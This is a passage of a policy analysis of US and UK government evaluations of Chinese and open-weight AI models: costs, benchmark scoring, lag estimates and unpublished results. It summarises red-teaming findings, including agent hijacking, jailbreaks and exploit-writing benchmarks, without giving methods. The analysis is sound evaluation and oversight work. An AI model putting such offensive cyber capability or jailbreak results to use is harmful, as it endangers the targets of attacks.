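V4 Pro is a third cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini here, almost entirely because DeepSeek charges so little for stored input. A company that won't send its data to DeepSeek would have to use another host or its own machines, and might not get that price. On a mathematics problem, where nearly all the cost is output, V4 Pro would be about 23% cheaper if both models wrote the same amount. It would have to write about 1.8 times as much as GPT-5.4 mini to cost 41% more.

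Counting only tasks that both models solve is fair in that it compares them on the same work, but it leaves out the money spent on failures. If two models each cost $1 per attempt, and one solves 80% of the tasks and the other 50%, the first costs $1.25 per solved task and the second $2. CAISI's method would rate them as equal. The method also favours easy tasks. On CAISI's hardest cyber benchmark in this evaluation, V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini each scored 32%, so the cost comparison can cover at most a third of the tasks.

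By November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. The committees also found that the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. They attributed the low prices partly to Chinese state support, which CAISI's method does not account for.

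### Adoption

Downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000%, to almost 11 times their January 2025 level. Rapid growth was to be expected, because DeepSeek released R1 and became widely known that month. The percentage alone does not show how DeepSeek compared with its American competitors.

Other figures from CAISI are mixed. A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as R1 had at the same age, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss, so gpt-oss had more than twice as many as R1. But Ticong reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model CAISI used for comparison.

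Downloads are also a poor measure of use. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into products whose customers never learn where the model came from.

### "American AI dominates"

When CAISI published the DeepSeek report, Lutnick said it was clear "that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The scores below, which CAISI reprinted in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, support that statement for some subjects but not others.

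| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
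| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The best American model was far ahead of DeepSeek in cyber tasks but led by only about one percentage point in general knowledge. DeepSeek V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks that CAISI listed, and gpt-oss on six. The results support NIST's narrower statement that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, but not the idea that American models as a group were far ahead of DeepSeek.

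CAISI was more careful than Lutnick. In disclaimers quoted by MeriTalk, it said that the measurements have known limitations and that including models in the report does not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task". Lutnick also said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results are a good reason not to run an agent on R1-0528, but they would be just as good a reason if DeepSeek were American. Members of Congress used the report much as Lutnick did. Darin LaHood, a Republican, told Axios that it might win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

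### Criticism and defence

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* is the harshest criticism of the report, which it calls a political hit piece. Hartford develops models without safeguards, and so has little sympathy with tests that mark a model down for answering harmful requests. Some of the objections are weak. Hartford complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek only with closed models, but gpt-oss, one of the four comparison models, is open-weight. Hartford also stresses that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware in the weights, which is true, but CAISI doesn't allege any in its main findings.

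Hartford argues more convincingly that CAISI blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to servers in China, and running the weights locally, which sends nothing. CAISI tested only local weights, so its results provide no evidence of what DeepSeek does with customers' data. A reader who sees national security warnings beside download figures could easily assume that they do.

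Hartford also objects that outsiders cannot check results from private benchmarks. This is a real drawback, but developers can more easily train on public benchmarks. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro, its own results put the model roughly level with American models two months old, while CAISI's tests, some of them private, put it level with one eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have selected the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Security tests have a further reason to be private, since publishing the attacks would help both attackers and developers who want a good score.

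Evidence from a Chinese state research institute, which has no obvious reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of Chinese products, also supports the general finding about safety. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) tested 15 models from three Chinese companies in 2025, including two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute's tests have identified high safety and security risks, though the institute published most of the results without naming the models.

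CAISI's later reports are its best defence. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, that V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on most benchmarks, and that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2. An office that designed its tests to make Chinese models fail would not have produced these results, or would not have published them. The later reports support the accuracy of CAISI's measurements more than its choice of questions. Hartford's complaint that CAISI looked for Chinese bias in American models but never for American bias applies to them too.

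## How the reports measure the lag of Chinese and open-weight models

CAISI's 2026 reports describe a Chinese model's abilities by naming an earlier American model that performs about as well. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the gap was about eight months. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. To get these figures, CAISI combines results from many benchmarks into one score and checks when American models reached that score, while UK AISI looks directly for an older closed model with similar results.

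CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones. This difference has mattered little so far, because the open-weight models compared are Chinese and the closed models that match them are American.

### From task results to a score

CAISI has not run every model on every benchmark, so a plain average score would depend on which benchmarks each model was run on. It therefore uses a method based on *item response theory* (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark task together with the ability of each model. Models run on different benchmarks can then be compared, as long as enough other models were run on both.

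Each model $i$ has an unknown ability $\theta_i$, and each task $j$ an unknown difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, are $e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$, so when two models A and B attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels:

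$$\frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B} = e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}.$$

The method assumes that the ratio is the same for every task, whether a mathematics problem or a cyberattack. This is its strongest assumption, and it allows a single number to summarise a model. More elaborate versions of IRT let some tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. CAISI chose the one-parameter version, in which tasks differ only in difficulty, because it is simple and predicts results well.

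Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most likely. If $y_{ij}$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the standard approach is to maximise

$$\sum_{i,j} w_j \left[\, y_{ij} \ln p_{ij} + (1 - y_{ij}) \ln (1 - p_{ij}) \,\right],$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of task $j$. For the V4 Pro evaluation, which used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. Without such weights, a benchmark with hundreds of tasks would swamp one with 30.

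Adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. CAISI converts abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds:

$$S = S_0 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\theta, \qquad \frac{\text{odds}_A}{\text{odds}_B} = 10^{(S_A - S_B)/400}.$$

Only differences between scores are meaningful. A difference of 200 points multiplies the odds by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, which the V4 Pro report rounds to three.

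### DeepSeek V4 Pro as an example

NIST lists these results for V4 Pro and three American models. The figures after "±" give 95% confidence intervals.

| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| Software | PortBench | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
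| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 46% | 79% | 63% | — |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 94% | 92% |
| Combined score | | 800 ± 28 | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 |

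GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are

$$10^{460/400} \approx 14$$

times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, its odds are one to one. V4 Pro's odds are then about 1 to 14, and it should succeed about 7% of the time. The difference matters much less on easy tasks. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, V4 Pro should still manage about 88%.

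V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by only 51 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is $\sqrt{28^2 + 46^2} \approx 54$ points, so the interval runs from −3 to 105. V4 Pro is probably the better model, but the interval narrowly includes zero.

### From a score to months

CAISI plots each score against the model's release date and fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than every earlier model from that country. In the assessment of GLM-5.2, these lines start with o1, the first frontier reasoning model. The lag is the time since American models were at the same level, measured as the horizontal distance on the chart. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

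NIST gives no uncertainty interval for the eight-month lag, but the scores allow a rough estimate of part of the error. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. The 28-point error in V4 Pro's score then corresponds to about half a month. This estimate doesn't include the error in the American trend, which adds further uncertainty.

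A larger problem is that progress was uneven. Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 in April. When a much stronger American model appears, the gap in ability widens, but the lag in months hardly changes because it is measured from the last American model at the Chinese model's level. V4 Pro would have been about eight months behind even if GPT-5.5 had been much weaker. The eight-month lag is also not a forecast of when DeepSeek will match GPT-5.5.

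### GLM-5.2 and the British comparison

In July, CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on 16 June. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In cyber, where CAISI fitted a separate statistical model, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier.

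Some of the two months that Chinese developers appear to have gained on their American competitors since V4 Pro may come from changes in the tests. The 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's overall score include a new cyber benchmark, ExploitBench, and leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed badly. Outside cyber, GLM-5.2's results were almost the same as V4 Pro's. It scored about one point higher on each science benchmark and about two points lower on PortBench, both well within the error.

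UK AISI wanted to know how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can download open-weight models with abilities that only closed models now offer. It compared the two kinds of model by their average success rates on 70 narrow cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older, and this held at all four difficulty levels. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

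On "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, the gaps were larger. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the cyber frontier. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on this range, although the institute's headline estimate for both models is four to seven months. UK AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

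The same post says the gap has narrowed since the institute measured it at six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The earlier figure comes from internal tests, so readers can't check it, and the new figure covers only two models.

The four-month estimate for GLM-5.2 in cyber is better supported, because CAISI and UK AISI reached it with different tasks. The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which places the model at about the level of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Irregular's tests, as on UK AISI's cyber range, GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of a long attack but never a whole one.

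### Kimi K3 and a score from 41 tasks

When the two institutes assessed Kimi K3 in July, Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so CAISI could not run the model on its own servers as it had run V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. According to NIST, they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Kimi K3's combined cyber score used only one of these tests, ExploitBench, while other models' scores used several benchmarks.

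ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks based on flaws found since 2023 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen flags per task record how far it gets, from crashing the engine, through reading and writing memory at will, to *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker take over the target. The score is the share of all flags the model captures.

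IRT can place Kimi K3 on the common scale using only these tasks because their difficulty is estimated from other models' results. NIST points out that the confidence interval is wider as a result. The interval does not account for the possibility that Kimi K3 is better at other kinds of attack than at exploiting a browser. If it is, its cyber score is too low, and running ExploitBench again would not reveal the error.

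NIST's main conclusion, that Kimi K3 was well below the best American models, still holds. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models averaged 20. On the range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already finished it, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

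The assessment does not express the gap in months. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in UK AISI's earlier tests, so Kimi K3 was perhaps five months behind on this range. The match between the two models is rough because Opus 4.6 never finished a run.

### Why GLM-5.2 has two ExploitBench scores

In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own earlier report, and the difference most likely comes from a change of setup. For the earlier report, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in the Inspect framework, turned on a feature called AutoNudge and allowed 300 messages per task. The joint assessment doesn't specify these settings.

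Z.ai's figures support this explanation. A table in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, which round to the numbers in the joint assessment. Z.ai and the institutes may have used the same version of the benchmark, or taken the scores from the same runs.

Chance could also explain part of the difference, because CAISI's standard error of 0.9 points looks too small. All four ExploitBench errors in its report match the standard formula for roughly 1,970 independent results, which is what 41 tasks with 16 flags and three attempts each would produce. But the flags in an attempt are not independent, since a model that cannot even crash the engine will not take it over either. In the extreme case where all 16 flags stand or fall together, only 123 independent results remain, and the standard error is

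$$\sqrt{\frac{0.214 \times 0.786}{123}} \approx 0.037,$$

or 3.7 points. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is therefore less certain than the published errors suggest, though its better result on "The Last Ones" points the same way.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and released the weights two weeks later, according to NIST. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks, and had held back the weights while testing and strengthening its safety controls. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI's September assessment found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

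Z.ai's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% with GLM-5.2 to 54.4% with GLM-5.3. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the ability to write attack code had more than doubled. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in Irregular's tests, in which GLM-5.2 had never completed a long attack.

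Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines cyber benchmarks into its own index and estimates the lag in months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 performs at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the index scores in *The Epoch Brief*: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (March), 162 for GPT-5.5 (April) and 165 for Mythos Preview (April). They warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

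Epoch's figure is longer than UK AISI's figure for GLM-5.2 because Epoch measured the lag as of October, when it published the figure, while UK AISI measures it at the open-weight model's release. At release, GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind, so the two estimates agree quite well. An open-weight model's lag is shortest at release and grows each month until a better open model appears.

In July, UK AISI said it could not tell whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 came close to GPT-5.5 within about four months, but in late October, six months after Mythos Preview's limited release, no open-weight model had caught up with it.

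The table puts the estimates on the same basis, with each lag counted from the launch of the Chinese model.

| Model | Evaluator | Subject | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | CAISI at NIST | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4 Pro | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
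| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | Both institutes, at NIST | The Last Ones | Opus 4.6 (rough match) | About 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI (Mantell and Stewart) | Cyber | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 4–5 months |

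### Smaller gaps on public benchmarks

Developers' own figures usually show a smaller gap. DeepSeek matched V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which gave a gap of two months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Z.ai's ExploitBench results put GLM-5.3 behind both.

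CAISI committed to its benchmark suite in advance, which answers the charge that it cherry-picked benchmarks for the combined score. That commitment doesn't apply to the chart in the V4 Pro report that contrasts DeepSeek's results with CAISI's. According to the caption, CAISI's half of the chart shows benchmarks on which V4 Pro lags, so a reader who looks only at the chart will overestimate the gap.

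Two of the nine benchmarks in the V4 Pro evaluation were not public, which guards against training on the test. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built. A model in PortBench gets a working command-line program and has to rewrite it in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. (CAISI does not explain how it fits these partial scores into a method designed for successes and failures.)

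The private tests do show larger gaps. V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points behind on the private PortBench. V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, but GPT-5.4 mini had a similar drop of 32 points. The likelier explanation is that PortBench is harder and better separates strong models from weaker ones, not that DeepSeek trained on the public test.

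The widest gap was on CTF-Archive, where GPT-5.5 beat V4 Pro by 39 points. Secrecy can't explain this gap either, because CTF-Archive is a public benchmark of 285 security challenges, and outsiders can repeat the test. V4 Pro's 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used item response theory (IRT) to estimate the result for the rest.

### How much the choice of domains matters

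The objection to the choice of domains is more serious than the objection to the private tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, yet its combined score was 199 points lower. The size of the gap depends partly on the weights. In a simple average of the percentages, Opus 4.6 leads by 4.8 percentage points if all nine benchmarks count equally, and by 7.7 if the five domains count equally, as in CAISI's method. Without cyber and abstract reasoning, the lead falls to 2.4.

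Equal weights also do not give the domains equal influence. Under the one-parameter model, the information that a task provides about a model's ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and only about 0.04 for one it solves 96% of the time. V4 Pro solved about 96% of the mathematics problems, so they provide little information about its exact ability. Its score depends mainly on benchmarks where it often failed, including the three where it was furthest behind GPT-5.5. This is reasonable, since tasks that every model solves can't be used to rank the models. But a company that wants a model for science questions should not expect V4 Pro to be eight months behind on them.

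The science results also conflict with the assumption of a single ability. If all FrontierScience tasks were equally hard, a 14-fold difference in odds would put V4 Pro at about 21% when GPT-5.5 scores 79%, but V4 Pro scored 74%. Variation in difficulty shrinks the expected gap, because both models solve the easiest tasks and fail the hardest, but it would have to be implausibly large to reduce the gap to five points. V4 Pro seems closer to GPT-5.5 in science than in cyber, and the ±28 on its combined score does not account for that difference.

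In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to a different practice, measuring all past models with one set of benchmarks. They argue that every benchmark is a product of its era. With IRT, CAISI can partly avoid this problem by adding new benchmarks while keeping older ones, such as Cybench, to connect new models with old. This assumes that the old and new tests measure the same ability, which is doubtful when one requires a short answer and the other requires hours of work as an agent.

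### Setups that favour one side

Since UK AISI did not tune its setup for open-weight models, the true lag may be slightly shorter than the four to seven months it measured. CAISI did more to accommodate the Chinese models, using their developers' recommended settings and, for GLM-5.2, Z.ai's mathematics prompt. But it ran every model with the same agent software and token budgets. That makes the comparison consistent, though a model might do better with software designed for it.

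The measured gap in the GLM-5.2 report is also wider because CAISI ran the capability tests on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer filters that apply to ordinary customers. This is the right comparison for judging what each country's developers can build, but the practical gap is smaller for an attacker without special access. On a task that the filters block, a downloaded GLM-5.2 may be the more useful model.

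## What the institutes do not publish, and why

Both institutes know much more about closed models than they publish. For example, CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to compare them with GLM-5.2, but it has never published a report on any of the three.

A test result may go unpublished for several reasons. The agreement that gave the institute access may restrict disclosure, or the test may be classified. The institute may think the finding too dangerous to publish, or lack the staff to write it up. Officials above the institute may stop a report. A result that is published may leave out the model's name or appear in a document that the developer wrote.

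### How many tests lead to a report

In the two years to December 2025, UK AISI tested more than 30 systems. It published three reports that named the models tested: the two joint reports of 2024, which covered one model each, and the alignment tests of three Claude models. Together, these reports covered five models, or at most one in six of the systems tested.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. By then there were five American reports on named models, or about one for every eight evaluations. Two were the joint reports, and the others covered the first three DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, CAISI gives the figure of 40 while describing its agreements with developers, and it needed no agreement to test the Chinese models. If all 40 evaluations were done under such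 agreements, only the two joint reports, both from 2024, count as published results, and the published share is at most 5%.

These ratios are rough. UK AISI counts systems and CAISI counts evaluations, and one model may go through several evaluations. Some of the tests were probably quick checks that would not fill a report.

NIST's list of releases includes no evaluation focused mainly on an American model since the evaluation of o1. The closest entry is a notice about CAISI's work with leading American developers. CAISI's post on cheating names several OpenAI models, but it is about faults in the tests.

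The likeliest explanation for this gap is CAISI's instructions, which call for it to publish evaluations of Chinese models but only to assess American ones. Lack of access can't fully explain the gap, because CAISI could test OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss without permission, and did, but only as a comparison for DeepSeek. Developers' objections are not an obvious explanation either, since UK AISI has published reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models while continuing to work with both companies. CAISI's silence about an American model is therefore not evidence for or against that model.

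### What the access agreements allow

Both institutes test closed models under voluntary agreements, which the public knows about mainly from announcements. On 5 May, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary's directions. Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can be classified.

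The notice lists three purposes for the agreements: sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements to products, and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities and international competition. It does not list informing the public as a purpose. It also does not specify whether a developer can read a report before publication, ask for changes or block its release.

The British announcements are no more specific on that point. The joint report on Sonnet says only that the institutes shared initial findings with Anthropic before the release. If Anthropic had a right to block findings, it did not block the safeguard results, which were the most embarrassing in the report.

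In its 2024 post on early lessons, UK AISI described the access it needs to test a model well. It wants both the version the developer plans to release and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch off safeguards, train the model further, and talk regularly with the developer's own evaluators, including about internal test results.

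Deeper access improves a test but gives the institute more information that it can't publish. For example, UK AISI's testers could read policy wording when they attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards, and publishing that wording would help other attackers.

According to the list of posts on its website, UK AISI also expanded its collaboration with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft on 5 May 2026, the same day as CAISI's notice. By 25 November, no title on the list announced an evaluation of a Google or Microsoft model.

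### The American framework of 2026

Executive Order 14409 added a second route to closed American models. The order, published on the White House website, lets developers give the government early access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. It also calls for the responsible agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn the result, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out. Breaking Defense adds that the National Security Agency's assessments have no opt-out, unlike the rest of the scheme.

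The White House finalised the framework for this testing in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The reported terms come from people familiar with the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees would have limited access.

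The government also reportedly told companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible. This makes the results more relevant to the released product but leaves less time to act on them. In 2024, UK AISI had considered the opposite compromise of doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model.

Cooperation has also become less voluntary than it was in 2024. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. The government then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again, and it worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July. This gives developers good reason to cooperate. But the government's stronger leverage has not produced more public results,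 and NIST's list has no evaluation report on any of these models.

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord creates another set of private findings. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company is to hire an independent auditor to check its internal controls, and a committee of its own board will evaluate the auditor's reports.

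Most of these restrictions don't apply to open-weight models, because an institute can test them without the developer's permission and so owes the developer no confidentiality. Nolan reports that the new framework appears to leave open-weight models out. If so, evaluations of closed American models will not be published, while evaluations of Chinese open-weight models still can be. That would make the imbalance in CAISI's reports permanent, regardless of what CAISI's staff want.

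Permission is not the only obstacle. CAISI had its own copy of GLM-5.2 but published nothing on the model's political content, the omission Khanna complained about.

### Reasons for withholding results

Some of the reasons come from the institutes themselves, while others are inferences from what they publish.

| Reason | Evidence for it | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous detail | UK AISI treats information on misusing models as extremely sensitive | Stated in general, inferred for the missing biology findings |
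| Private tests | UK AISI does not want to reveal its full methods, even to developers | Stated |
| Commercial secrets | UK AISI applies government rules for commercially sensitive information | Stated |
| Classified work | CAISI's agreements and the June order provide for it | Stated as a possibility, not for any particular report |
| Staff time | Good tests take weeks, and CAISI is small | Inferred |

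The clearest omission is in biology. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on Sonnet and o1. US AISI published biology scores, but from a public benchmark with no questions about weapons. Readers therefore got the less sensitive evidence, from which they can learn little about the danger that prompted the tests.

A year later, the Trends Report gave scores from UK AISI's private biology questions without naming the models. The institute evidently thinks some biology scores are safe to publish if nobody can tell which model earned them. This suggests it worries that a would-be attacker could use high scores to choose a model if the models were named. The worry is more serious if the model's safeguards are weak, and the same report on Sonnet showed that a jailbreak could get that model to comply with almost any harmful request.

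UK AISI treats cyber differently, and has named the models that broke into Zero Energy and given the cost of an attack. It doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that companies can respond to bad news about cyberattacks by patching their systems and watching their networks, while a hospital can do much less if it learns that a certain model is good at virology. The biology posts of October 2026 fit this pattern, since their titles and summaries are about safeguards and access controls, not the abilities of named frontier models.

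Even before anyone writes a report, UK AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its private tests. A developer that kept the questions could train on them, even by accident, which would make later scores less meaningful. This is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but a much weaker reason to keep the scores secret.

Commercial secrecy can hide the fact that a test took place. UK AISI gives a code name to each main AI company and to each pre-deployment exercise, and it restricts information to named groups of staff who need it. This is reasonable before a launch, because a leak about the test would reveal an unannounced product. After the launch, the model's existence is no longer secret, so this reason can't justify years of silence about a test, though details of the safeguards may still need protection.

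Limited staff time probably explains more of what goes unpublished than either institute admits. If a public report took a team as long as UK AISI's lightest round of tests, one to two weeks, 30 reports would take 30 to 60 weeks. A large institute could spare that time, but it would run fewer tests. CAISI is in a worse position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader.

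### The reported pause at CAISI

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the executive order, though CAISI would keep testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the original Wall Street Journal story of 9 June, which cited unnamed sources. The story linked the instruction to growing concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also described a dispute inside the administration, where some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

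The White House has not confirmed the instruction, and the published record suggests it was narrower or shorter than the headlines implied. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, 38 days after the story. The Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 reports followed. All three are about Chinese models, so the pause may never have applied to them, or it may have ended by mid-July. The pause also can't explain the lack of reports on American models, which had already lasted almost 18 months.

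CAISI (2026) dated its GLM-5.2 assessment 8 July, but the text includes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, the day NIST released the report, so someone was still editing it nine days after its official date. It is not known whether publication was delayed for clearance by other officials or for ordinary corrections.

In August, Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify reported actions: removing two of CAISI's leaders, deleting documentation about the testing agreements, and blocking model reports. By November, ABC News was reporting that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, since NIST had published the GLM-5.3 evaluation in September and guidance on method after that, but NIST's list does show no new model evaluations after GLM-5.3.

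Attempts to get the framework itself through the courts have had little success. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages of records, but these revealed the policy only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it had made in September.

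### Results that come out elsewhere

Some results reach the public through the developer's system card. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported that UK AISI's universal jailbreak succeeded. UK AISI also tested GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch, but it has no post with that model's name in the title.

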